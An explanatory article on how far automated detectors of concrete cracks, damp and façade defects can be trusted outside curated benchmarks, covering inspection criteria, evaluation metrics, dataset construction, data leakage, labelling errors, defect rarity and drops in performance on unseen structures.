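# How reliable automated detection of cracks, damp and façade defects is outside curated datasets

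## What the software does and how it is scored

Automated defect detection uses image-recognition software to find visible damage on bridges, façades, roofs and other structures. The photographs come from drones, vehicles or phones. A trained model, called a detector, marks places that may show a crack, a rust stain or a patch of damp, and an inspector reviews the marks. The software is attractive because close-up inspection by hand is slow, needs ropes, lifts or lane closures, and puts people at height.

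Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled images, and the scores can be high. *Deep Learning for Automated Crack Recognition* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, 2025) describes an early network that reached an F1-score, which balances missed cracks against false marks, of 90% after training on 500 photographs of concrete. The same network produced so many crack-like artefacts that nobody could measure crack widths from its output. A detector can therefore score well on benchmark images without producing usable results, even before it has to handle the dirt, odd angles and bad light of a real site.

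### What inspectors look for

Concrete cracks nearly everywhere, and most cracks are harmless. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Structure Inspection Manual* (2024) separates nonstructural cracks, caused by drying and temperature changes, from structural cracks, which appear where load stretches the concrete beyond its strength. A crack's position and direction help to tell the two apart. A diagonal crack that rises at about 45 degrees from near a support suggests shear, while a random network that looks like a road map usually comes from shrinkage.

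Crack width also affects the rating, but the limits depend on the kind of beam. In ordinary reinforced concrete, Wisconsin DOT puts cracks narrower than 0.012 inches (0.3 mm) in the mildest of its four condition states. In prestressed concrete, where tensioned steel strands compress the member, the third state begins above 0.009 inches (0.23 mm). A crack 0.25 mm wide is therefore in the mildest state on a reinforced beam and the second-worst on a prestressed one, though the two beams may look identical in a photograph. Under the protocol of the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the team leader should notify the bridge's owner of any crack in prestressed concrete wider than 0.006 inches (0.15 mm).

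Corrosion of the steel inside is often the more dangerous process. Rust takes up seven to ten times the volume of the original steel, according to the Wisconsin manual, and the pressure splits the concrete along the layer of bars. Inspectors call this hidden split a delamination. When the loose piece falls, it can hit someone, and it leaves a hollow called a spall, often with the reinforcement exposed at the bottom. Corrosion also thins the steel, which still has to carry the same load. Reinforced members usually have several bars to share that load, but prestressed strands have less margin. Forensic studies after a beam failure in 2005 found that lightly corroded strands had lost 20% of their tensile capacity and heavily pitted ones up to 29%.

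Damp can show as efflorescence, a white deposit of salts that water carries out through the concrete, usually along a crack. A light deposit does not weaken the concrete, but heavy efflorescence with rust stains is a sign that the concrete has lost strength. On buildings, damp also appears as dark patches, stains and failing plaster.

Façades also have render, tiles, brick and cladding panels, any of which can come loose, and the main danger is to people below. Falling terracotta killed someone in New York in 2015. A loose panel may be slightly out of line without showing any crack.

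Delamination is hard to detect in an ordinary photograph, which shows at best a discoloration, a surface crack or a rust stain over the split. Inspectors find it by tapping with a hammer and listening for a hollow sound, or by using infrared cameras, which pick up temperature differences above the split when the weather is right.

### From photograph to marked defect

The process starts with the ground sampling distance, the width of wall each pixel covers. When the camera faces the wall squarely, this equals the pixel's size on the sensor times the distance to the wall, divided by the focal length. Doubling the distance doubles the width each pixel covers.

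Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Inspect Any Crack*, tested how camera distance affects measurements of crack width. They used a phone to photograph one crack, 1.5 mm wide by caliper, from eleven distances. Out to 30 cm, the software's estimate stayed within 1.3% of the caliper measurement. The estimate rose to 2.02 mm at 40 cm and 6.06 mm at 1.2 m, four times the true width. At 1.2 m, the software also detected only part of the crack, in four disconnected pieces. They recommend a resolution of 0.08 mm per pixel or finer for measuring width, though they tested only one crack and one phone, so the exact threshold may differ for other cracks and cameras. At that resolution, a photograph of 5,712 by 4,284 pixels covers about 46 by 34 cm, so a wall of 300 square metres would need some 1,900 photographs, even without overlap. Surveys that only need to detect cracks can be done from further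 away.

Next the software usually cuts the photograph into tiles and analyses each one separately, because models take small inputs. Rostami and colleagues trained theirs at 256 by 256 pixels. Shrinking the whole photograph to that size would merge about 22 pixels into one across its width, and a crack three or four pixels wide would almost disappear. Tiling keeps the crack visible but cuts out its surroundings. At 0.08 mm per pixel, a 256-pixel tile shows a patch of wall about two centimetres across, in which a crack and the edge of a joint can look much alike.

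The model then computes a score for each tile, normally between 0 and 1. Most detectors are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image and combine edges and textures into larger shapes. Transformers compare every patch of the image with every other, so a faint line at one end can help the model detect a faint line at the other. Developers first train large pretrained models, also called foundation models, on enormous general image collections and must then adapt them to defects. Before any training on cracks, a small version of Segment Anything 2, a general model for outlining objects, reached an F1-score of at most 13% on a set of road-crack images. After Rostami and colleagues adjusted fewer than one in a thousand of its parameters, it reached 68% on the same set.

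The detector marks anything that scores above a set threshold as a defect. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a defect. Lowering the threshold makes the detector mark more real defects, but also more false ones.

Some systems then map the detected defects to positions on the building. *ASIP-Planner* (2026), a planning system for drones that inspect indoor surfaces, uses Segment Anything to divide each photograph into regions and a box-drawing detector to look for cracks inside them. It then projects what it finds into a 3D model built from laser scans. *TileNet* (2026), which covers drone inspection of flat roofs, leaves this mapping to future work. Its model gives a yes or no for each tile, an operator assesses the flagged defects, and the results go into a report. The drone takes about one photograph a second, which *TileNet* describes as enough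 time for the operator, but that will depend on how many tiles the detector flags.

A person who reviews only the flagged photographs can reject false calls (marks where there is no defect) but will not see defects in the unflagged ones.

### Whole images, boxes and pixels

"Crack detection" can refer to three different tasks. Classification labels a whole image or tile "crack" or "no crack". Object detection draws a box around each defect. Segmentation marks every pixel that belongs to the defect. *Deep Learning for Crack Detection*, a review by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), concentrates on segmentation because image labels and boxes are too coarse to describe a crack. A box around a long diagonal crack, for example, contains mostly sound concrete.

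Segmentation also allows the software to measure a crack's width. For each point along the crack's centreline, the software in *Inspect Any Crack* finds the distance to the nearest edge and doubles it to get the width. At 41 places on ten cracks, photographed from 20 cm, these widths differed from caliper readings by 7.3% on average. The software then combines the greatest width with the area that the crack network spans into a severity score from 0 to 100. Segmentation requires somebody to trace the cracks in the training images by hand. A yes-or-no answer for each photograph may be enough for an owner who only wants to know which ones to open first.

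Scores from these tasks are not comparable. If a single crack crosses 30 tiles and the detector flags 20 of them, it has found 67% of the damage when scored by tile but 100% when scored by crack. An inspector who follows the flags will see the rest of the crack.

### Counting hits, misses and false calls

Nearly every published score is calculated from the same few counts. Suppose a survey produces 1,000 tiles and careful checking finds defects in 50 of them. The detector flags 60 tiles, 40 of them correctly.

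| | Defect present | No defect |
|---|---|---|
| Detector marks the tile | 40 hits | 20 false calls |
| Detector leaves it unmarked | 10 misses | 930 correct |

In a simple example, a detector checks 1,000 image tiles, 50 of which show a defect, and marks 60 tiles, 40 of them correctly. Recall is the share of real defects that the detector marks, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its marks that are real defects, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. The F1-score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 73%. F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a good score by marking everything. Accuracy, the share of all tiles judged correctly, is 97%, but a detector that marked nothing would still get 95%. Precision drops when defects are rarer on site than in the test images.

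A missed hairline crack lowers recall as much as a missed 3 mm crack. Engineers who care about the difference use probability of detection, the chance of finding a defect as a function of its size.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap of the marked and true areas divided by their combined area. It equals hits ÷ (hits + misses + false calls), which is 40 ÷ 70 = 57% in the table. When IoU and F1 come from the same counts, either can be calculated from the other, since IoU = F1 ÷ (2 − F1). For example, the adapted model in *Inspect Any Crack* has an F1 of 62.5% on its main test set, which is equivalent to its IoU of 45.5%. Comparisons between products should therefore use the same measure for both.

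Pixel-level IoU penalizes small errors heavily when cracks are thin. If a crack is three pixels wide and the detector's mask is the same width but shifted one pixel to the side, they share two of the four pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 50% even though an inspector would accept the mask. A middling pixel score can therefore mean either missed cracks or just imprecise edges, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

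When software marks defects with boxes, a common rule counts a detection as correct only if the IoU between the predicted box and the true one is at least 0.5. If the two boxes are the same size but offset by half their width, the IoU is only one third. The rule then records both a missed defect and a false detection, even though the predicted box covers half of the true one.

Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single score threshold. The detector's marks are ranked from highest score to lowest, and precision is calculated at each mark that matches a real defect. If there are four real defects and the ranked marks are hit, hit, false call, hit, precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 0.75. The missed fourth defect contributes zero, so AP is 2.75 ÷ 4, or 69%. Benchmarks differ in the details of the averaging. The mean AP over defect classes is called mAP. Both figures need to be reported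 with the IoU rule, because a given AP is easier to reach at an overlap of 0.5 than when averaged over stricter overlaps. AP summarises performance across all score thresholds, whereas an owner has to run the software at one of them.

A façade photograph often shows several things at once, such as a crack, a rust stain and some vegetation. The exact match ratio is the share of images on which the detector gets every label right. It falls quickly as the number of labels grows. If there are six labels and the detector gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right on only about 74% of images.

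### Training, validation and test images

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set to make choices such as which version to keep and where to put the threshold. They should use the test set for neither, so that its score estimates performance on new images. But a test photograph may differ little from a training photograph. It can show the same wall, taken a metre to the left. A stricter test uses a held-out structure, a bridge or building that contributed no images to training or tuning.

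A detector can also be tested on a separate image collection, and its score does not always fall. Rostami and colleagues tested their adapted model on three collections it had not trained on and got an average F1 of 69.9%, compared with 62.5% on its own test set. Presumably those collections were easier. A score depends on the images as well as the detector, so a single figure cannot separate their effects.

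Distribution shift is a difference between the images a detector was trained on and those it is used on. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection*, list the usual sources for drone photographs of bridges: changing light, low contrast, blur from vibration or poor focus, haze, shadows, slanted views and image noise, all of which change the image without changing the concrete.

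Shift can also come from the way people assemble a dataset. *Synergistic Perception and Generative Recomposition* (2026) presents drone photographs of 112 residential buildings, labelled for cracks, spalling, rust stains, degraded plaster, vegetation and contaminants. An automatic filter removed images with too much background clutter, using prompts such as "pipes", "windows" and "air conditioners". This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but a detector trained on the remaining images will have seen few cluttered scenes, and apartment blocks usually have many windows.

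## Reading a published accuracy figure

A figure such as "98% accurate" describes how a detector performed on a particular set of cropped and labelled photographs. Researchers test many concrete-defect detectors on the same few public collections, which differ greatly in how closely their photographs resemble those from a real inspection.

### Where the photographs come from

*SDNET2018* (Dorafshan, Thomas and Maguire, 2018) describes a collection from Utah State University of 230 photographs, 54 of bridge decks, 72 of walls and 104 of pavements. The decks were full-scale sections stored in a laboratory, not parts of bridges in use, and the walls and pavements were on campus. The team used one 16-megapixel camera, half a metre from the surface, in light of 1,500 to 3,000 lux, which is far dimmer than direct sun. They cut the photographs into 56,092 tiles, each showing about 6 by 6 cm of concrete,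 and labelled each tile as cracked or uncracked. About 15% are cracked.

The collection deliberately includes shadows, stains, joints and rough finishes, and its cracks are 0.06 to 25 mm wide. At this distance a pixel covers slightly less than a quarter of a millimetre, so the narrowest cracks are only about a quarter of a pixel wide. They can appear at most as a faint darkening, both to labellers and to detectors.

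The 40,000-image concrete crack set also comes from a campus. For *Concrete Crack Images for Classification*, Özgenel (2019) cut 458 high-resolution photographs of buildings at the Middle East Technical University in Turkey into tiles of 227 by 227 pixels, 20,000 with cracks and 20,000 without, an average of about 87 tiles per photograph.

The bridge crack dataset BCD started as 2,068 drone photographs. In *Automatic Bridge Crack Detection Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), researchers at Tianjin University explain that every photograph contained a crack, so they cut each into quarters to get some crack-free images. They discarded the blurred quarters, leaving 6,069 images, two thirds of which show cracks. Their description gives the number of photographs but not the number of bridges or the camera's distance from the surface.

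The CODEBRIM dataset is closer to inspection practice. For *Meta-learning Convolutional Neural Architectures for Multi-target Concrete Defect Classification* (2019), Mundt, Majumder and colleagues collected 1,590 photographs of 30 bridges, using four cameras at varying distances and angles, in changing weather. They used flash in dark areas and a drone for inaccessible ones. They aimed for about 0.1 mm per pixel, which an ordinary camera with a 50 mm lens achieves from 1.5 m. The labels cover cracks, spalls, efflorescence, exposed bars and corrosion stains, and one image patch can have several.

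The CODEBRIM team left out bridges without defects and most photographs without defects. They also drew a box around each defect by hand and gave the networks they tested only the cropped boxes. A CODEBRIM score therefore measures how well a detector classifies a defect that a person has already found. Flotzinger, Rösch and colleagues (2024) point out in *dacl1k* that the shape of the crop also hints at the defect type, since long, narrow patches usually contain cracks.

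*OmniCrack30k* (Benz and Rodehorst, 2024) combines 20 existing collections into 30,017 images of asphalt, ceramic, concrete, masonry and steel, with the cracks marked pixel by pixel. Cameras and shooting distances vary by source. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, one of the 20 collections consists of 118 phone photographs of roads in Beijing, another of image patches from eight laboratory wall specimens, and a third of 11,000 image patches from more than 50 bridges in service.

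| Collection | Subject | Photographs | Images for scoring | Share showing a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDNET2018 | Stored deck sections, campus walls and pavements | 230 | 56,092 tiles | 15% |
| 40,000-image set | Campus buildings | 458 | 40,000 tiles | 50% |
| BCD | Bridges, by drone | 2,068 | 6,069 quarters | 67% |
| CODEBRIM | 30 bridges | 1,590 | 7,860 cropped boxes | 68% |
| OmniCrack30k | Roads, walls, bridges and other surfaces | 20 merged collections | 30,017 images | Mixed |

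The number of images in a dataset is a poor measure of its variety. SDNET2018 has seven times as many images as CODEBRIM, but they all come from one campus and one camera. *dacl10k* (2023) covers more than 100 bridges with only 9,920 images.

### Typical scores

Detectors that only classify a tile as cracked or uncracked have scored around 90% or more for years. The 2018 benchmark for SDNET2018, now of historical interest, used AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Pretrained on general images, AlexNet reached an accuracy of 91.9% on decks, 89.3% on walls and 95.5% on pavements. *An Embedded System for Image-based Crack Detection* (2021) describes a method that passed 95% on all three surfaces. The Tianjin network reached 96.4% on BCD in 2019.

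Recent figures are similar. *Construction Quality Monitoring with Deep Learning-Based Automated Concrete Crack Detection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports 95.7% accuracy on an enlarged version of the 40,000-image set. *TinyML pipeline for efficient crack classification in UAV-based structural health inspections* (Zhang, Nürnberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1-score of 93.8% on SDNET2018 with a network small enough to run on a drone's microcontroller.

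In SDNET2018, 85% of the deck tiles, 79% of the wall tiles and 89% of the pavement tiles are uncracked, so a detector that never reported a crack would reach those accuracies on test tiles with the same mix. AlexNet's 91.9% accuracy on decks means it made a little over half as many errors as such a detector would, a real gain but one that sounds less impressive than 91.9%.

Scores drop when the task gets harder. On CODEBRIM, the best network of Mundt and colleagues got every label right on 72% of the test patches. Flotzinger, Rösch and colleagues (2022) raised that to 73.7% in *Building Inspection Toolkit*. The same results can truthfully be reported as a much higher figure if each defect type is scored separately. Mundt and colleagues note that getting all labels right on 65% of patches corresponds to roughly 90% accuracy by that measure.

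Marking cracks pixel by pixel on OmniCrack30k gives lower figures still. Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2025), in *Segment Any Crack*, report an F1-score of 61.2% and an IoU of 44.1%. They first shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels, which must have lost some thin cracks.

A claim of 98% accuracy therefore most likely refers to yes-or-no classification of image tiles. Four checks help to judge how well that accuracy would hold up on a real structure.

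### Tiles from one photograph in both training and test sets

Two image tiles cut from the same photograph share the concrete, the light, the camera and often the crack. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector can score well by recognising a surface from its training data, a problem called data leakage.

In the BCD test, for example, the Tianjin team cut the photographs into quarters before picking 4,856 quarters at random for training and 1,213 for testing. On average, about three of a photograph's four quarters survived the blur filter. For a test quarter with two surviving neighbours, the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, so nearly every test image came from a photograph that was also used in training. The quarters do not overlap, so the detector still had to judge a new piece of concrete. Only a rerun that kept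 all the quarters of each photograph in the same set would show how much of the 96.4% is due to leakage.

Cross-validation does not remove the problem. Nguyen and colleagues split their images into K parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the rest, using five values of K up to 201. This shows how much the score varies between splits, but with roughly 90 tiles per photograph, nearly all of a test tile's neighbours from the same photograph are in the training data when K is large. Their enlarged set also has about 26,500 cracked tiles, against 20,000 in the original. The extra tiles are presumably altered copies, since the team rotated, flipped and brightened images. They describe splitting the enlarged set, so a tile could be in the training data while its mirror image is in the test data.

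In the original SDNET2018 benchmark, the test sets hold almost exactly a tenth of the tiles for each surface. For decks that is 1,361 tiles, or about five and a half photographs' worth, which suggests that the team split the data by tile, not by photograph. Zhang, Nürnberg and colleagues split the same collection more safely, keeping all tiles from one photograph in the same set. Their score is lower than many others on SDNET2018 but more believable, although the training and test photographs still come from one campus.

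Leakage can also occur when one collection includes images copied from another. Before merging their 20 sources, Benz and Rodehorst shrank each image to a 32 by 32 pixel fingerprint, in four rotations, and looked for near matches. They found that one popular collection, Khanh11k, contained three copies of the images from an older road set, scattered across its training and test parts. Another collection was Khanh11k under a different name. They removed the duplicates, but this kind of search does not detect different patches of the same wall.

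Leakage also affects general image collections. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found it in most of the collections it examined, both within and between them. Models memorised near-identical images as well as exact copies. The paper recommends removing leaked images from the training set, or from the test set if that is impossible.

Keeping all boxes from one photograph in the same subset may still not be enough to separate training data from test data, because two photographs of one bridge share its concrete and weathering. Mundt and colleagues had split CODEBRIM by photograph from the start. They then retrained their twelve networks with six whole bridges held out, three for validation and three for testing. Every network scored lower on the three test bridges than on the original test set, by 4.5 points on average and by as much as 8.5. On the three validation bridges, ten of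 the twelve scored higher than on the original validation set, and the average rose by 1.7 points.

Mundt and colleagues did no tuning on either group, so both are fair tests, but the results differ. The mix of defects had also changed, with more cracks and less efflorescence. The team calls the results similar to the original ones, which is reasonable for the average, but the result for any three bridges clearly depends on which three they are. This matters to an owner, who is usually concerned with one bridge.

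A paper or supplier should be able to state in one sentence how the images were divided into training and test sets. A random split is a warning sign if the images are tiles. Splitting by photograph is better, but an owner needs a split by structure, or by project for façades. The difference can be large, since detectors that scored above 70% on public concrete collections did far worse on the inspection photographs in dacl1k.

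### Wrong and disputed labels

A test score measures agreement with the labels, and some labels are wrong. Flotzinger and colleagues (2024) found many errors in SDNET2018 and used a cleaned copy with 643 fewer tiles. In *An Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Image-based Crack Detection* (2021), experts reviewed the same dataset, and the researchers retrained their network after removing or changing doubtful examples.

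Even a small rate of labelling errors matters when most tiles are sound. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the 11,595 deck tiles labelled uncracked in SDNET2018 are actually cracked. A perfect detector would mark these 232 tiles as well as the 2,025 labelled cracked, and its measured precision would be about 90%. A score close to 100% on uncleaned labels is therefore suspicious, because the detector may have learned the labellers' mistakes.

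Cleaning a test set can also raise a detector's measured accuracy. Deleting the image tiles that people find hard to judge makes the test easier, but the site will still have those surfaces. How well the figure reflects performance on site therefore depends partly on whether the people cleaning the data corrected the doubtful labels or dropped the tiles.

Some labels are disputable rather than wrong. BCD deliberately keeps images in which a crack just clips the corner of the tile. One source collection in OmniCrack30k labels the broken edges of spalls as cracks, which others would not. Mundt and colleagues found that even a civil engineer has great difficulty telling the edge of a delamination from a crack in a single photograph taken square to the surface, and they labelled both as cracks in CODEBRIM. A detector that calls a delamination a crack is therefore scored as correct on CODEBRIM,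 even though the owner may be dealing with concrete about to fall rather than a harmless crack.

The CODEBRIM team went through all the boxes once for each defect type, because annotators made fewer errors when they looked for one thing at a time. This does not measure how often two annotators would have agreed, and the descriptions of SDNET2018, the 40,000-image set and CODEBRIM give no such figure. Disagreement is likely. Flotzinger and colleagues (2022) note that inspectors can classify the damage on the same structure differently, and Zhang and colleagues call the manual labelling of cracks subjective and possibly inconsistent. If two competent people agree on 95% of tiles, a detector with 98% accuracy has mostly learned to reproduce one person's labels.

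Some labels also start as a detector's output. Drouyer (2020), in *An "All Terrain" Crack Detector obtained by Deep Learning on Available Databases*, needed pixel labels for 1,000 SDNET2018 images, so he let his own network draw the cracks and then corrected the drawings by hand. This saves a lot of work, but a person correcting a drawing may overlook a faint crack that the network missed and that they would have marked when starting from scratch. The labels would then favour similar detectors.

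### How common defects are in the test set

Cracks are much rarer on most structures than in the benchmarks, and this alone can ruin a detector's precision. Take a detector with a recall of 95% and a false-call rate of 5%, meaning that it marks 5% of the sound tiles. Here is what happens with 10,000 tiles:

| | Half the tiles cracked | 1 tile in 100 cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked tiles | 5,000 | 100 |
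| Correct marks | 4,750 | 95 |
| False calls | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The detector and its accuracy are the same in both columns, but five out of six marks in the right-hand column are false. If p is the share of tiles with a defect, R the recall and f the false-call rate, then precision = pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)f). When defects are rare, precision depends mainly on the false-call rate. To get back to 95% precision with 1 tile in 100 cracked, the detector could make only five false calls on 9,900 sound tiles, a rate of 0.05%, which is a hundred times lower than before.

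A façade of 300 square metres contains about 83,000 tiles of the SDNET2018 size. If 1 in 100 is cracked, this detector would produce roughly 800 correct marks and 4,100 false calls. The false calls probably cluster along joints and stains, where an inspector can dismiss many at a glance, so checking them may take less work than the count suggests. Even so, only about one mark in six would be correct, far below 95% precision.

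Many studies balance their test sets, often for good training reasons. Zhang, Nürnberg and colleagues used 8,400 cracked and 8,400 uncracked tiles from SDNET2018. If their precision and recall were both 93.8%, in line with their F1-score, the false-call rate would be about 6%. Precision would then fall to 73% if 15% of tiles were cracked, as in the full SDNET2018 dataset, and to 13% if 1 in 100 were. *Transfer learned deep feature based crack detection using support vector machine*, a 2024 comparison on SDNET2018, BCD and the 40,000-image set, also used balanced classes and warns that an imbalance can change the results.

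A test set may even contain no uncracked tiles. *Automatic bridge crack detections* (2026) trains and tests a model for drone inspection on only the 2,025 cracked deck tiles of SDNET2018. Because every test image contains a crack, the test can show how well the model traces cracks but not how often it would wrongly mark one on a clean tile.

Recall and the false-call rate do not depend on how common defects are, provided that the images are otherwise alike. An owner can therefore combine them with a rough guess of p to estimate the precision for any structure. Flotzinger and colleagues (2022) publish recall for each defect type, because engineers mainly want to know how much damage a detector overlooks. Their best CODEBRIM model found 88% of the cracks but only 76% of the efflorescence, a difference hidden by its headline figure of 73.7% of patches fully correct. Both recall figures are based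 on only about 150 examples, so small differences between models mean little.

### How wide the annotators drew the cracks

When a detector marks pixels, its score also depends on how thickly people drew the cracks in the labels. If an annotator traces a crack with a line one pixel wide and the detector marks a band five pixels wide along the same path, only one marked pixel in five overlaps the label, so the IoU is 0.2. Recall is 100%, precision 20% and the F1-score 33%, although the detector found the whole crack. A one-pixel mark on a five-pixel label also gives an IoU of 0.2, but precision is then 100% and recall 20%.

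Annotators differ widely in how thickly they draw cracks. Benz and Rodehorst list the share of pixels labelled as crack in each collection, before and after thinning the labels to a centreline. Dividing the first share by the second gives the average width of the drawn cracks. It is one pixel in several road and stone collections, about three in the Beijing road photographs, nearly ten in a mixed collection called DeepCrack and about 26 in Crack500, a set of close-up pavement photographs. Some of this variation is real, since the cracks and the camera distances differ. But a width of exactly one pixel throughout a collection is a drawing convention, and a detector trained on thick labels will score poorly there even if it finds every crack.

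Drouyer tested how much the scoring rule affects accuracy. He trained networks on one collection, tested them on another and scored each twice, once pixel by pixel and once counting a mark as correct if it lay less than five pixels from a labelled crack. A network trained on Crack500 and tested on the Beijing road photographs had an F1-score of 49% under the strict rule and 74% under the tolerant one. For a network trained on SDNET2018 and tested on the same photographs, the score rose from 62% to 89%. He attributes most of the low strict scores to differences in labelling, but some networks did perform poorly. The one trained on the Beijing photographs and tested on Crack500 rose only from 29% to 52%, and even under the tolerant rule it found 38% of the labelled crack pixels.

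Benz and Rodehorst built such a tolerance into their benchmark. They thin both the labelled crack and the detector's mark to centrelines and count a point as matched if the other line passes within four pixels. They then calculate IoU using these points instead of pixels. The best model in their 2024 comparison reached 64%, at least ten points ahead of the others. This figure and the 44.1% reported in *Segment Any Crack* both come from OmniCrack30k, but they are not comparable because the 44.1% is a strict pixel-by-pixel IoU.

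The centreline score suits an owner who wants to know where the cracks are. It ignores width, so a detector that drew every crack three times too wide could still get a perfect score. Someone who has to decide whether a crack in a prestressed beam is wider than 0.23 mm needs a separate test that compares the detector's width measurements with gauge readings.

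## Crack and concrete detectors on structures they have not seen

An owner who buys a detector will run it on photographs taken by different people, with different cameras, of different concrete from those in its training data. The nearest published equivalent is to train a detector on one collection and test it on another. This is a harder test than holding out a few bridges from the same collection. Mundt and colleagues saw only small average changes in performance when they held out whole bridges from CODEBRIM, but the same team had photographed and labelled every bridge. Performance usually drops far more on another team's photographs.

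Missed defects explain only part of that drop in performance. Annotators also mark cracks differently, and a detection threshold that worked on the old images may not suit the new ones.

### Public collections against inspection photographs

Flotzinger and colleagues built dacl1k to test whether detectors trained on public data work on real inspection photographs. They took 1,474 images from the archives of authorities and engineering offices. The images are whole photographs, unlike the CODEBRIM patches, and vary in camera, angle, light and resolution. Civil engineering students were trained to label each one for cracks, efflorescence, spalling, exposed bars, rust or no damage, and received feedback on every batch of about 100.

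The team then trained MobileNetV3, a compact convolutional network, on public datasets added one at a time. They started with CODEBRIM, then added MCDS, a smaller set of bridge defects photographed with one camera held square to the surface, then the BCD crack images, and finally SDNET2018. The table gives the results in per cent. The last two rows come from a second round with better training settings.

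| Training images | Exact match, own test set | Exact match, dacl1k | Crack recall, dacl1k | Exposed-bar recall, dacl1k | Rust recall, dacl1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODEBRIM | 70.6 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 9.4 | 38.4 |
| CODEBRIM, MCDS | 70.4 | 17.4 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 14.3 |
| CODEBRIM, MCDS, BCD | 81.5 | 17.4 | 12.5 | 5.7 | 16.1 |
| All four public sets | 77.8 | 16.4 | 21.3 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| dacl1k only | 23.3 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 35.8 | 70.5 |
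| dacl1k only, tuned | 31.5 | 31.5 | 42.5 | 56.6 | 68.8 |
| CODEBRIM, MCDS, BCD and dacl1k, tuned | 74.6 | 32.4 | 36.3 | 60.4 | 74.1 |

The detector trained on three public sets got every label right on 81.5% of its own test images but on only 17.4% of the inspection images. Adding BCD had raised the test-image figure by 11 points, presumably because BCD's small tiles need only a yes or no for cracks and are easy to get right. It did not change the figure for the inspection images.

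Exact match is a harsh measure. If a photograph shows a spall with a rusty exposed bar, a detector that marks the spall and the bar but not the rust scores zero for that image, the same as one that marks nothing, although an inspector would gladly accept the first result. Labels are also sometimes incomplete. Flotzinger and colleagues found that labellers often recorded only the most obvious of several overlapping defects and missed many cracks hidden by efflorescence. A detector that correctly marks a crack the labeller missed also scores zero for that image.

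A rough reconstruction from the percentages gives a test set of 219 photographs, of which 46 show no damage and 80 show cracks. On that count, software that always answered "no damage" would have scored 21%, better than every detector trained only on public data. The three-set detector's 17.4% corresponds to 38 photographs. It recognised 34 of the 46 undamaged ones, so if it marked nothing else on those, it got only four of the 173 damaged photographs completely right.

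Recall avoids most of these objections because it is calculated separately for each defect type and is not lowered by defects that the labellers overlooked. The detector found the cracks in 10 of 80 photographs (12.5%) and the exposed bars in 3 of 53 (about 6%). The 2022 model from the same group had found 88% of the cracks and 93% of the exposed bars in CODEBRIM, so the drop is large, and it affects the defects that matter most for strength.

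A lower threshold might recover some of the missing recall, but Flotzinger and colleagues give one recall figure per defect and no precision, so the number of extra false detections is unknown. Shrinking the photographs probably accounts for another part of the loss. In the first round the network received images of 224 by 224 pixels, while the median inspection photograph measures 1,024 by 1,365, so the narrowest cracks may disappear. The owner still ends up with a missed crack, but one lost in resizing is easier to fix than a failure to detect a crack that is visible in the resized image.

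The second round supports this explanation. Using 512-pixel images raised the exact-match score on dacl1k from 25.1% to 28.8% for one version trained on both public and inspection photographs. The same change lowered its score from 77.2% to 75.9% on the mixed test set, which consists mostly of public images. Choosing the image size by results on the mixed set, which is larger and gave higher scores, would have led to the worse setting for inspections.

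Training on inspection photographs helped much more than adding public ones. The best detector got 71 of the 219 photographs right (32.4%), and a version trained without any public defect collection got 69. The team tried ten test resolutions and several ways of altering the training images and reported the best combination, so even 32.4% may be slightly generous. The best detector found the cracks in only 29 of 80 cracked photographs, while the version without public data found them in 34. Recall was higher for rust (74%) and spalling (73%), so a first pass for those two defects looks much closer to being useful.

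To see what the best detector had learned, the team plotted 330 images from each collection, placing images near each other if the detector represented them similarly. It represented each image as a list of 960 numbers. The images mostly grouped by collection. Cracks from dacl1k did not sit next to cracks from CODEBRIM, and within most groups the damage types were mixed together. This suggests that the detector relied partly on features that identify the source of a photograph, a form of shortcut learning.

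### Yes-or-no classifiers on other people's tiles

Classifying a tile as cracked or uncracked is an easier task, and some transfers between collections work very well. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained four networks on each of six public collections and tested them on the other five. The strongest was VGG16, an older convolutional network, which scored between 91% and 100% on held-back images from the collection it was trained on. It scored 99% on a 40,000-image set from Turkey after training on 30,000 tiles of concrete and pavement from Nigeria, and 96% when the two sets were swapped. Both sets consist of close-up tiles, half of them cracked.

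One of the six collections consists of tiles from photographs of historic brick warehouses in Hamburg. VGG16 trained on phone photographs of concrete classified 6% of these tiles correctly. Nearly all the tiles are sound, since a network that found almost no cracks scored 97% on them. VGG16 must therefore have classified more than nine in ten sound tiles as cracked. Mortar joints probably caused these errors. Differences in labelling style can't explain them, because no reasonable labeller would call that many tiles cracked.

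Training on the brick tiles produced the opposite failure. Cracks are very rare in that set, and VGG16 learned to label most tiles uncracked. Its accuracy on SDNET2018 was 83%, but about 85% of that dataset is uncracked. Its recall, averaged over cracked and uncracked tiles, was 50%, the same as giving one answer every time. On the two balanced sets, its accuracy fell to 54%.

Material alone does not determine how well a detector works on a new structure. After training on photographs of a fourteenth-century mosque in Cairo, VGG16 scored 91% and 93% on the two balanced concrete sets, with similar recall. All these results come from single training runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the brick failures are too large to be explained by variation between runs.

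### One crack collection to another, pixel by pixel

Asadi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same segmentation network separately on each of five crack datasets and tested each version on the other four. Their paper, *CrackSegFlow*, is mainly about synthetic training images, but this first test used only real ones.

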